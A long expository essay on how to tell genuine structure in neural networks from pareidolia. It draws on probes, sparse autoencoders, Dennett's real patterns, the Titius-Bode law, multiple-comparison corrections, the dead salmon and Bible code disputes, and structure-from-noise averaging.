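# Telling real structure from pareidolia when interpreting neural networks

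## What counts as a real pattern inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts these weights, which start out random, until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out those mechanisms by studying the network's internals.

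Researchers find many kinds of patterns inside neural networks, such as directions that track whether a text is cheerful or gloomy, units that respond to a single topic, and groups of parts that seem to follow a recognisable procedure. Some of these patterns are really in the network, but others are pareidolia, which means seeing a meaningful pattern in material that does not contain it, like a face in a cloud. Psychologists can induce pareidolia in the laboratory with images of pure noise, and a network contains far more material to search for patterns than a cloud does.

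### What interpreters look at

For each token of the input (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still favour for its size. In a simplified example with three entries, "great" might give (2, 1, 0) and "awful" might give (−1, −2, 1). A direction is a line through the space of such lists, and a list's position along it is a single score. For the direction (1, 1, 0), we multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results, which gives 3 for "great" and −3 for "awful".

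A probe is a small model that finds such a direction from labelled examples. An analyst collects the activations for a few hundred reviews, labels each review favourable or unfavourable, and uses an algorithm to adjust the multipliers until the score separates the two groups. The analyst then tests the probe on new reviews.

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this limit. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers, provided that few concepts are active at a time. An SAE learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries researchers call latents. For "The soup was superb", it might activate one latent for food and one for praise. Analysts name each latent after reading the texts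 that activate it most strongly. However, the rebuilt activations lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million latents, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers credit with a given behaviour. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an account of experiments by the company Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by arriving internally at Texas and from there at Austin. The parts that carry out those two steps make up a circuit.

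Researchers use "feature" in different ways. Most mean a direction, or some other structure in the activations, that they think represents one concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace, meaningful or not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a feature must correspond to something in the outside world, and the model must use that correspondence to do a task. Under that definition, calling a direction a feature asserts that the model uses it, which is often the point in dispute.

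### Where else a pattern can come from

A pattern in a network's activations may come from the input data rather than from anything the network has learned to compute. For example, negative film reviews contain words like "awful", and any network that represents different words with different numbers, even an untrained one, will reflect that difference in its activations.

A pattern can also come from the method of analysis rather than the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example about a unit in an image network that responds to static. A common technique searches for the image that activates a unit most, but for this unit it may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Circuit diagrams carry a related risk. The technique in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* draws them from a "replacement model", a more readable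 model that approximates parts of the original, so a step in the diagram may exist only in the replacement model.

An apparent pattern can also come from the analyst, who picks the layer, the examples and the name. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting pictures by eye can work as a Rorschach inkblot test, in which people report what is already on their minds. Joshi and colleagues cite a precedent in topic modelling, where software sorts words into clusters and people gave meaningful titles to arbitrary ones.

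### Four claims about one property

"The model represents sentiment" can mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest: that the activations contain information about a review's sentiment, that training put it there, that the model uses it, and that the model uses it through the specific algorithm the analyst describes.

There is often good evidence that a pattern is present in a network. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in GPT-2 small using prompts such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". Five methods, including a probe, found much the same direction. The similarity between any two methods' directions was between 73% and 99%, where 100% means identical and a random direction scored under 3%.

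An accurate probe can also be reading something other than its target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with a short argument. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it complains, and let N do the same for the food. A probe that outputs T ranks every review with good service above every review with bad service. So does a probe that outputs T + 0.5N, because its scores are 1 or 1.5 for good service and 0 or 0.5 for bad. The two probes are equally accurate, but the second one's score changes even when only the opinion of the food changes.

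A probe trained to detect one property can also respond to another that correlates with it in the training data. Klein trained probes for service on reviews in which the opinions of food and service matched nine times in ten. Among probes about as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. When food and service varied independently in the training reviews, the shift for comparable probes fell to between 2% and 28%. An analyst who claims that a property is present in a network therefore has to specify the property and which related ones they have ruled out.

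Finding a property in a network does not show that training put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found "responses" in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, tested this with sentiment. The paper trained probes on each layer of BERT, an early language model, to detect the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes comfortably beat guessing at every layer. The paper then repeated the test with BERT's weights reset to random values 100 times, and at no layer were the trained model's results statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, as its later layers did score somewhat higher, but the probes' success is not evidence that it did. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the middle layers of the trained model did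 beat the random networks.

A claim about training is a claim about a process, and the finished network is one snapshot of that process. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* and add that a researcher who averages over random seeds has already decided to treat whatever varies between runs as noise.

Showing that a network uses a pattern requires changing the network and watching the output. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. In another small model, pythia-1.4b, they swapped the value along a direction between favourable and unfavourable phrases. This flipped 53.5% of the verdicts when they used a direction fitted for its effect on the output, compared with 16.8% for the probe's direction and 0.6% for a random one. The probe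 had found something the model uses, since its direction had much more effect than a random one, but the fitted direction changed the output more reliably.

The gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answer can be wider. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE latents. Only about 12% of the probe's most heavily weighted latents were also among those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Deleting the shared latents flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The averages over five reruns were closer, at 10.5%, 5.9% and 1%, but the order was the same in every run. In a speech model, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports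 directions from which a probe could read the speaker's emotion, even for new speakers. Replacing them changed the model's answer at most about 2% of the time.

A successful intervention does not show that a network normally relies on the direction being changed. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, claims that a probe can recover human preferences from the activations and that an intervention can change the verdict. It declines to claim that the judge relied on the probe's direction in reaching its own verdict.

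The strongest claim is that a network uses a particular algorithm. For the film-review prompts, Tigges and colleagues describe a circuit of nine attention heads, which are parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. The circuit finds the emotive words, writes their sentiment to the later word "movie", and reads both the words and that summary when it predicts the ending. A simpler algorithm, in which the final position reads directly from the emotive words, would give the same answers, so only interventions at the word "movie" can distinguish the two. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore warns against assigning a role to an attention head merely because removing it hurts performance, restoring it helps, and a probe can read the right property there. Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one true algorithm to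 find.

Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, but does not always imply it. For example, a trained layer could use sentiment information that the layers below it only passed along from the words.

### Dennett's test for a real pattern

All four claims assume that a pattern can be real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test for this in *Real Patterns* (1991). He was interested in whether beliefs exist or are only a convenient way of talking, but he illustrated the test with frames of 900 black and white dots. In each frame, ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, and a program then flipped some of the dots at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

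Suppose the black-and-white rule takes 60 bits to state. Each exception adds 10 bits to give its position, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is enough to number 900 dots. With 1% of the dots flipped, there are 9 exceptions, and the whole description takes 60 + 90 = 150 bits. With 10% flipped, it takes 960 bits and saves nothing. A better code takes advantage of exceptions being rare and specifies them in about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the share of dots flipped and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

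| Dots flipped | Rule plus listed positions | Rule plus efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 bits | 133 bits |
| 10% | 960 bits | 482 bits |
| 25% | 2,310 bits | 790 bits |
| 33% | 3,030 bits | 883 bits |
| 50% | 4,560 bits | 960 bits |

At 25% noise the bars are still easy to see, and the better code shows that they are real. At 50% noise no pattern remains. So a real pattern can be very noisy, and an analyst using a clumsy description may miss it.

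More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, Brown uses a complicated rule and expects few, and both get rich. Interpreters are often in the same position. One describes a layer with a single sentiment direction and a lot of noise, and another describes it with fifty latents and less noise.

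This test is too easy to pass to show what a network *does*. Film reviews differ in sentiment, so knowing the sentiment helps to describe the activations of even a randomly reset BERT. The pattern is real, but it comes from the reviews. The speech model's emotion directions also pass, although the model's answer hardly depends on them. Martínez and a co-author have since restated the criterion using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. This measures compression more precisely, but it still can't identify which patterns the network uses.

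The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard than Dennett, holding that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also appears as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought this asked too much, since order can emerge from many small causes with no tidy process behind them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) extends Dennett's view to language models, arguing that a grammatical theory can describe a real pattern in a network that has no dedicated circuit for it. That seems right for claims about behaviour. But the claim that nine attention heads carry out three steps is about the network's internal structure, so it has to meet Fodor's standard, and a short description of the data is not enough to support it.

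### The order of the checks

Dennett's test also requires counting the names needed for every possible frame, so calling one frame "F" is not as short a description as it looks. Similarly, an analyst who reports the most striking of 16,000 latents should first count the patterns that the search could have found. The second check is to run the method on material that lacks the structure. Both checks bear on whether the property is present at all. The third is to choose the right comparison. A comparison with untrained networks can support the claim that training put the property there.

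After that, someone who doesn't know the expected answer should read the evidence. This helps check that the pattern is named correctly and that this property, rather than a similar one, is present. Predicting something the pattern was not fitted to strengthens the same claim. If the prediction is about the network's behaviour, it also indirectly supports the claim that the property is "used". Direct support for that claim requires an intervention, and support for the stated algorithm requires interventions on which rival algorithms would give different results. Repeating the work with new seeds, data and models comes last because it takes the most resources. It can show whether training produces the property regularly or did so only once, and how far any of the other claims holds beyond the network where the pattern was first seen.

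## Counting the patterns that could have been found

A close fit between a pattern and some data is weak evidence if the analyst could have tried many patterns and reported the best one. One of statisticians' longest disputes over this problem concerns a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun.

### The Titius-Bode law

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius found a sequence of numbers that roughly matched the distances of the six known planets, and Johann Bode published it in 1772. Hayes and Tremaine (1998), in *Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws*, write the sequence as

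r = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ

Here r is a planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance. Venus has i = 1, the Earth has i = 2, and so on outwards. Mercury gets i = −∞, which makes the second term zero.

| Body | i | Formula (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Venus | 1 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
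| Mars | 3 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Asteroid belt (Ceres) | 4 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Jupiter | 5 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 6 | 10.0 | 9.58 | 4% |
| Uranus | 7 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Neptune | 8 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% |
| Pluto | 9 | 77.2 | 39.5 | 95% |

When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance from the Sun was within 2% of the next number in the sequence. The formula also gave a distance between Mars and Jupiter where no planet was known, and astronomers began finding asteroids there in 1801. These two successes are stronger evidence for the formula than its match with the original six planets, because nobody had used Uranus or the asteroids to devise it. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was at 30 AU, while the formula predicted 39. Astronomers had widely accepted the law until then, according to *Is it a coincidence* (*Astronomy* magazine, 2006).

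Eight good matches out of ten are less surprising than they look, because the law's supporters had a lot of freedom. They could choose the three numbers 0.4, 0.15 and 2. They could give Mercury an i of −∞, although the sequence calls for 0, which would put Mercury 42% too far out. They could count the asteroid belt as a planet, although its total mass is far smaller than any planet's. They could excuse Neptune and Pluto, or excuse only Neptune and give its place to Pluto, which lies close to the predicted 38.8 AU. The statistician Bradley Efron described the exercise as fitting "a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions".

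### How much the fit is worth

To find out whether a fit is surprising, we need a null model, a system built to lack the claimed structure. We put it through the same analysis and compare the results. For the planets, a null model is a procedure for placing them at random. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed distances are under the law than under the null model. Someone can multiply their earlier odds on the law by the Bayes factor to get the odds they should hold afterwards. For example, a sceptic who starts at 1,000 to 1 against the law should move to 2 to 1 against after learning that the Bayes factor is 500.

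In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good calculated a Bayes factor of 300 to 700 in favour of Bode's law, a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. As Hayes and Tremaine recount, his null model scattered the planets evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a planet was as likely to fall between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20. He counted the asteroid belt as a planet and left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. His result already included a division by 5 to penalise these omissions, but the 5 was a guess. There are 120 ways to leave out three of ten bodies, so an analyst with no prior reason to pick those three might divide by as much as 120 instead, which would cut the Bayes factor to somewhere between 12 and 30.

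Efron repeated Good's analysis in 1971 with a different null model. From Venus outwards, each gap between neighbouring planets is wider than the one before, except for the last, between Neptune and Pluto. Efron required his random planets to have increasing gaps too, and the Bayes factor fell to 1.6. That would move the sceptic's odds only from 1,000 to 1 against to 625 to 1. In 1988 Conway and Zelenka used the same null model, left out only Pluto, calculated a more realistic penalty for doing so, and got a factor of about 1.

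Hayes and Tremaine reject this null model because nothing in physics requires increasing gaps, and Efron required them only because the Titius-Bode law implies them. A null model that already contains much of the pattern will fit the pattern well, so a low Bayes factor against it does not show that the pattern is an accident. Good's null model errs in the opposite direction by allowing planets to orbit so close together that their gravity would soon disrupt the system, so no astronomer will ever observe one like it.

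Hayes and Tremaine therefore built random systems that had some chance of lasting. They drew nine distances between 0.2 and 50 AU on Good's logarithmic scale and threw the system away if any two neighbours were too close. They tried nine rules for what counted as too close, starting with no limit. Most of the stricter rules used the Hill radius, which is roughly the distance within which a planet's gravity outweighs the Sun's. Under the strictest rule, they drew an average of 2,820 systems for each one they kept. They collected 4,096 systems under each rule.

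They then fitted each system with the general formula a + bcⁱ, choosing the best a, b and c. They also allowed each system the exceptions that astronomers had made for ours. A fit could ignore up to three of the nine planets, which gave 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 choices. It could also add one empty place, like the one between Mars and Jupiter, at the widest gap. Each choice could be made with or without the empty place, so every system got 260 fits.

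| Exceptions allowed | Random systems that fit better than the Solar System |
|---|---|
| Up to three planets ignored, no empty place | 15% to 70% |
| Up to three planets ignored, one empty place | as few as 4% |
| None, but the asteroid belt counts as a planet | 2% to 10% |

Without the empty place, the Solar System's fit was ordinary. Its sum of squared errors was three to six times smaller than the random average when the random planets could be any distance apart, but this advantage disappeared under the stricter spacing rules. With the empty place and three ignored planets, the sum was 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average.

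An earlier version of the study, *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (1997), converts these shares into Bayes factors using a rough formula of Efron's. If Q is the share of random systems that fit better, the Bayes factor is 1/(6Q). A share of 4% gives a factor of about 4 and a share of 2% gives about 8, so even the most favourable comparisons are far below Good's 300.

Hayes and Tremaine think these figures still overstate the evidence for the law. Astronomers chose the exceptions because they helped the Solar System fit. If the planets had been elsewhere, astronomers might have split them into two groups with a formula for each, or invented some other exception. A fair test would give every random system the exceptions that suited it best, but nobody can list every possible exception. So the 260 fits are a minimum count of the patterns that astronomers could have found.

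The regular spacing itself is probably real, and it has a simple explanation. Lecar's *Bode's Law* suggested in 1973 that random distances give nearly constant ratios if neighbouring planets cannot be too close. For example, suppose each planet has a zone that extends a third of its distance from the Sun in both directions, and these zones cannot overlap. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each will be twice as far out as the last. The Solar System can therefore have roughly geometric spacing without any more specific law.

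The choices made in an analysis can also produce a match. Under strict spacing rules, the ratio c in the random systems clustered around 2, the Solar System's value. Hayes and Tremaine warn against reading much into this. If nine planets are spaced by a constant ratio from 0.2 to 50 AU, that ratio must be (50/0.2)^(1/8) = 1.99, so the clustering reflects the range they chose.

The choice of null model is still open to dispute. Lynch (2003), in *On the Significance of the Titius-Bode Law*, ran similar simulations and found that the probability of a chance match was sensitive to the restrictions he placed on the random orbits. He concluded that the evidence could not settle whether such laws are significant. Krommydas and Scardigli (2025), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, argued for a general version of the law using 32 systems with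 at least five planets each. Their 2023 preprint reports that real systems fit much better than 4,000 artificial ones. This is evidence of more than regular spacing only if the artificial systems also had to be stable.

Astronomers have also tested the general law's predictions on planets around other stars. As Krommydas and Scardigli recount, Bovaird and Lineweaver used the law to predict 141 undiscovered planets in 68 systems. In *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, Huang and Bakos (2014) searched three and a half years of data from the Kepler space telescope for 97 predicted planets in 56 of the systems. They found candidates near five of the predicted positions. Some of the other planets may be too small to detect, or may never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. Even so, Huang and Bakos call the law's predictive power questionable.

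Researchers who interpret neural networks have the same kinds of freedom as the astronomers. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to a model's activations for nine words, tries all 12 layers, and may set aside up to three words as outliers. There are 130 ways to choose which words to set aside, so one type of curve allows 12 × 130 = 1,560 possible fits. The researcher has to try the same 1,560 fits on a null model, or the comparison will be biased towards the trained network.

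### Correcting for many tests

In many searches, the analyst runs the same test in a known number of places, which makes the correction easier. Suppose an analyst averages BERT's activations over each film review and, in each of 12 layers, finds the first 50 principal components, the directions along which the averaged activations vary most. Testing whether each component correlates with the reviews' sentiment takes 12 × 50 = 600 tests.

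A p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as strong as the one observed. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If they test 600 components and none has anything to do with sentiment, each test still has a 5% chance of being significant, so about 600 × 0.05 = 30 components will be. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with 20 independent tests, and practically 100% with 600.

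The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance of even one false positive among the 600 tests, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 600 × 0.05/600 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

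Bonferroni is strict, and an analyst who uses it will miss many weak but real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction accepts some false positives but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share among the results that pass. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than its limit of 0.05 × k/600, and accepts all of the first k results. Suppose the five smallest p-values are as follows and all the others exceed their limits.

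| k | p-value | 0.05 × k/600 | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.000083 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.00018 | 0.000167 | fail | pass |
| 3 | 0.00022 | 0.000250 | fail | pass |
| 4 | 0.00030 | 0.000333 | fail | pass |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.000417 | fail | fail |

The second result passes Benjamini-Hochberg even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the fourth result's p-value is below its limit. For a single headline claim, such as "this component encodes sentiment", Bonferroni is the safer choice. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an analyst who wants a list of candidates to investigate and can tolerate a few false positives.

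Neighbouring layers often hold similar activations, so 600 tests may amount to far fewer independent ones, which would make a Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. A permutation test avoids this problem. The analyst shuffles the sentiment labels among the reviews, reruns all 600 tests, and records the smallest p-value. After a thousand shuffles, the analyst checks how often this value was at least as small as the smallest p-value from the unshuffled data. Each shuffle preserves the similarities between layers, so the comparison accounts for them.

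### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known demonstration of uncorrected testing comes from brain imaging. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a response. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest and counted a response wherever at least three adjacent voxels had p-values below 0.001.

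Two clusters passed, one in the salmon's brain cavity and one in its spinal column. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, by controlling either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, nothing passed, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 would pass even a threshold of 0.001 by chance. Researchers at the time often combined such thresholds with a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "responses" in pure noise almost every time. All the major software packages offered corrections, but only 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used one. At one conference poster session, the figure was 21%.

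According to *Go Figure*, a paper about how neuroscientists present their images, the message of the salmon study was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. People often cite the study instead as evidence that brain scanning does not work, a misreading that *Go Figure* attributes partly to the salmon paper's only figure. That figure shows the uncorrected clusters, while the corrected result, with no clusters, appears only in the text.

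*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a counterpart for language models. It ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then tested the principal components in each layer for a correlation with sentiment and coloured those with a p-value below 0.05. The resulting chart has coloured cells scattered across it, even though the network has learned nothing. The paper deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and says these weak correlations would probably not survive either Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg.

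These corrections deal only with chance. With enough sentences, patterns in even a random network could survive them because of how the reviews are worded, so a claim that training produced a pattern still needs a comparison with randomised networks.

Searching also exaggerates the size of an effect. With 300 sentences, a component that has nothing to do with sentiment will usually have a correlation with it between about -0.11 and 0.11. But the strongest of 600 such components will typically have a correlation of about 0.19 or -0.19. If an analyst picks that component for its correlation and then reports the correlation from the same sentences, the reported effect is due to chance. Bennett and colleagues describe the same mistake in brain imaging, where researchers choose voxels for their high correlation and then present that correlation as a finding.

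Splitting the data helps with both problems. The analyst can search all 600 components using half of the sentences, choose one, and test only that one on the other half. The second half then involves a single test, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies, and the correlation there gives a fair estimate of the effect. However, each half contains fewer sentences, which makes weak effects harder to detect.

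### Choices that no correction counts

The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, but researchers also make choices they never think of as tests. The Bible code dispute shows how much these choices can matter. *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, 1994) looked for words spelled out by evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew text, such as every tenth letter. Such words turn up in any long text. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) found "mail" and "bombs" close together in the manifesto of the Unabomber, who sent bombs by post. But Witztum and colleagues claimed that related words in Genesis were closer together than chance would allow.

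They tested this with the names of 32 famous rabbis and their dates of birth or death, all from long after Genesis was written. They measured how close each rabbi's names were to his own dates, then matched rabbis with dates at random a million times and counted how often the random matches were closer. They used four measures of closeness, and on the best measure only about 4 random matches in a million did as well as the true match. They multiplied this by four, the Bonferroni correction for using four measures, and got a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

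They had corrected for the four measures. They had also used a new list of rabbis, rather than the one from an earlier experiment, to avoid appearing to fit the test to the data. The referees for *Statistical Science* didn't believe in the code but could not find the mistake, and the journal published the paper as "a challenging puzzle".

McKay and colleagues traced the result mainly to the choice of names. A medieval rabbi might have a personal name, a family name, several nicknames and an acronym, each with more than one spelling. Witztum and colleagues used fewer than half of the available names and followed no fixed rule in choosing them. To show how much freedom this allowed, two members of McKay's team made their own list for the same rabbis, keeping 83 of the original names, dropping 20 and adding 29. With the new list, a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* appeared to contain the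 code at odds of one in a million, and they found nothing of interest in Genesis.

Twenty yes-or-no decisions about which names to include can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, different lists. Many of those lists are nearly the same, so they do not amount to a million independent tests. But searching through them could still turn up a very small p-value by chance, and correcting for four measures would not account for that search.

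The researchers also had to choose how to write the dates. McKay and colleagues identified eight regular ways to write a date in Hebrew, which can be used in 255 combinations. Witztum and colleagues used a combination of three. On the four measures of success that McKay's team examined, this combination ranked first twice, third once and sixth once. The result also depended on very little of the data, since removing the four most influential rabbis changed the odds from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

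McKay and colleagues were struck that nearly all the small changes they tried, to the dates and to the measure of closeness, weakened the result. If the code were real, there would be no reason to expect arbitrary changes to hurt the result so much more often than they helped it. McKay and colleagues do not claim that anyone tried all 255 combinations. If a researcher picks names that work well with one way of writing dates, the same names will usually do worse with another, so the date forms can look carefully chosen when only the names were.

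McKay's team also asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian at Tel Aviv University, to list names for the same 32 rabbis without looking at the original list. With his names, 23% of random matches did at least as well as the true one, even on the best of the four measures. For 26 rabbis whom neither experiment had used, the figure was 40%. Robert Kass, the editor who had published the original paper, accepted that the team had solved the puzzle. He compared the problem to a clinical trial without a strict protocol, where each departure from the plan creates more opportunities for a surprising result.

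Interpreters have a similar freedom when they choose prompts. A study of sentiment might use the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE". The researcher has to decide which adjectives to include, how to phrase the rest, and which examples to discard because the model handles them oddly. Each decision may be reasonable, and the researcher may honestly forget having made it. McKay's methods work well here too. An interpreter can change one arbitrary choice at a time, remove the few most influential prompts, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the results to write a new set.

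### What to record

Researchers can explore a network freely as long as they report how they searched when they present the final claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. When researchers want to test a claim, the paper asks them to report how much the result varies with their analysis choices. It also asks them to disclose whether they considered only a short list of candidate explanations, so that readers can treat that restriction as an assumption.

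The record should include every layer and component the analyst examined, even those that showed nothing. It should also include the prompts, with discarded wordings and the reasons for excluding any example, and every metric, since an analyst who tries both correlation and probe accuracy has two chances to find a pattern.

Counting everything the analyst tried can change whether a result is significant. Suppose the best of the 600 components has a p-value of 0.00005, which passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00008. If the analyst also tried three prompt templates and two metrics, the 3,600 tests lower the threshold to about 0.000014, and the result fails. If the analyst had also looked for five other properties before settling on sentiment, there were 21,600 tests and the threshold is about 0.000002.

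Abandoned hypotheses like those five are the easiest part of the search to lose, because a finished paper has no natural place for them. Analysts should write them down when they drop them rather than rely on memory. S. Z. Havlin, the bibliographer who said he had chosen the rabbis' names, explained his criteria about a decade later, after McKay's team had questioned the list. He acknowledged several mistakes and could not always remember why he had made a choice.

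## Checking whether the method produces the pattern by itself

Correcting for multiple tests guards against patterns that occasionally appear by luck, but not against a pattern that the method of analysis produces every time, because that pattern will pass any threshold. Researchers can check for this by running the method on data that cannot contain the pattern, such as pure noise. If the pattern still appears, finding it in a network is evidence about the network only if it is clearly stronger in the network than in the noise.

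### Einstein from noise

Biologists often work out the shape of a protein from electron microscope images of many frozen copies. A strong electron beam would damage the protein, so they use a weak one, which makes each image mostly noise. They line the images up and average them, which cancels much of the noise and leaves the shape. To line them up, they commonly shift each image until it best matches a template, a picture of what they expect the protein to look like.

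If the images contain only noise and no protein, and the template is a portrait of Albert Einstein, the average of the shifted images will look like Einstein.

A four-pixel example shows why. Let the template be (1, 0, 0, 0), one bright pixel followed by three dark ones. Each noise image has four random pixel values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To score a shift, a computer multiplies each pixel by the matching template pixel and adds the results, so the score here is the value of the first pixel. The best shift therefore moves the brightest pixel to the front, with pixels that fall off one end returning at the other. The highest of the four values averages 1.03. Because the four pixels still add up to 0 on average, the other three average about −0.34 each. Averaging the shifted images therefore gives (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34), which is again one bright pixel followed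 by three dark ones. Without the shifts, all four pixels would have averaged 0.

The same thing happens with a full-size portrait. For any fixed shift, the match between noise and template is 0 on average, but the best match out of many shifts is positive on average. The match between the final picture and the template equals the average of these best matches, so it is positive too.

Collecting more images makes the problem worse, because it reduces the random variation that was hiding the false picture. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel of the final picture will typically be about 0.07 away from 1.03 with 100 images, and about 0.007 away with 10,000.

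*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) works out which parts of the portrait come through. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The phases largely determine where we see edges and outlines. The paper proves that the phases in the averaged noise converge to those in the template as the number of images grows. The mean squared error in the phases falls in inverse proportion to the number of images, and the phases of the template's strongest waves converge fastest. The strengths need not converge to the right values, so the average is recognisably Einstein but not an exact copy. The proof assumes a common type of random noise, but the paper also shows that the average correlates positively with the template under much more general conditions.

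*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) uses rotations instead of shifts. The template was a three-dimensional cloud of 4,000 points in the shape of Mickey Mouse, and each observation was 4,000 random points. Yin and Ling rotated each observation to match the template, and the head was visible in the average of 10,000 rotated observations. They proved that the average keeps the template's main axes, although it may stretch the shape along them.

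Real data usually contain some signal, so Yin and Ling also considered noise with a weak signal added. In cases like the Mickey Mouse example, a weak signal's effect on the expected average is proportional to the square of its strength. A signal a tenth as strong has about a hundredth of the effect, while the template contributes as much as before. Even a stable average of data that contain a real signal can therefore show mostly the template.

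Balanov and colleagues describe a real dispute over this problem. In 2013, the journal *PNAS* published a three-dimensional structure of an HIV molecule. It then published four more articles arguing over whether the images used to build the structure contained the molecule or only noise.

Selecting data can have the same effect as aligning them. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) searched 1,000 images of pure noise for patches that matched a template of a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. They passed the 200,000 best matches to RELION, a standard program that sorts images into groups and averages each group. RELION had no access to the template, but the averages looked like views of the ribosome because of the selection alone.

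Researchers who interpret neural networks use both techniques. They rotate one network's activations to line them up with another's, and they collect the texts that most strongly activate a latent before naming it. These texts will have something in common even if the latent is a random direction, because the analyst chose them all for matching that direction. When an analysis involves a template, a quick test is to swap in a different one and see whether the result changes to resemble it, as it would if the data were noise.

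### Waves from a random walk

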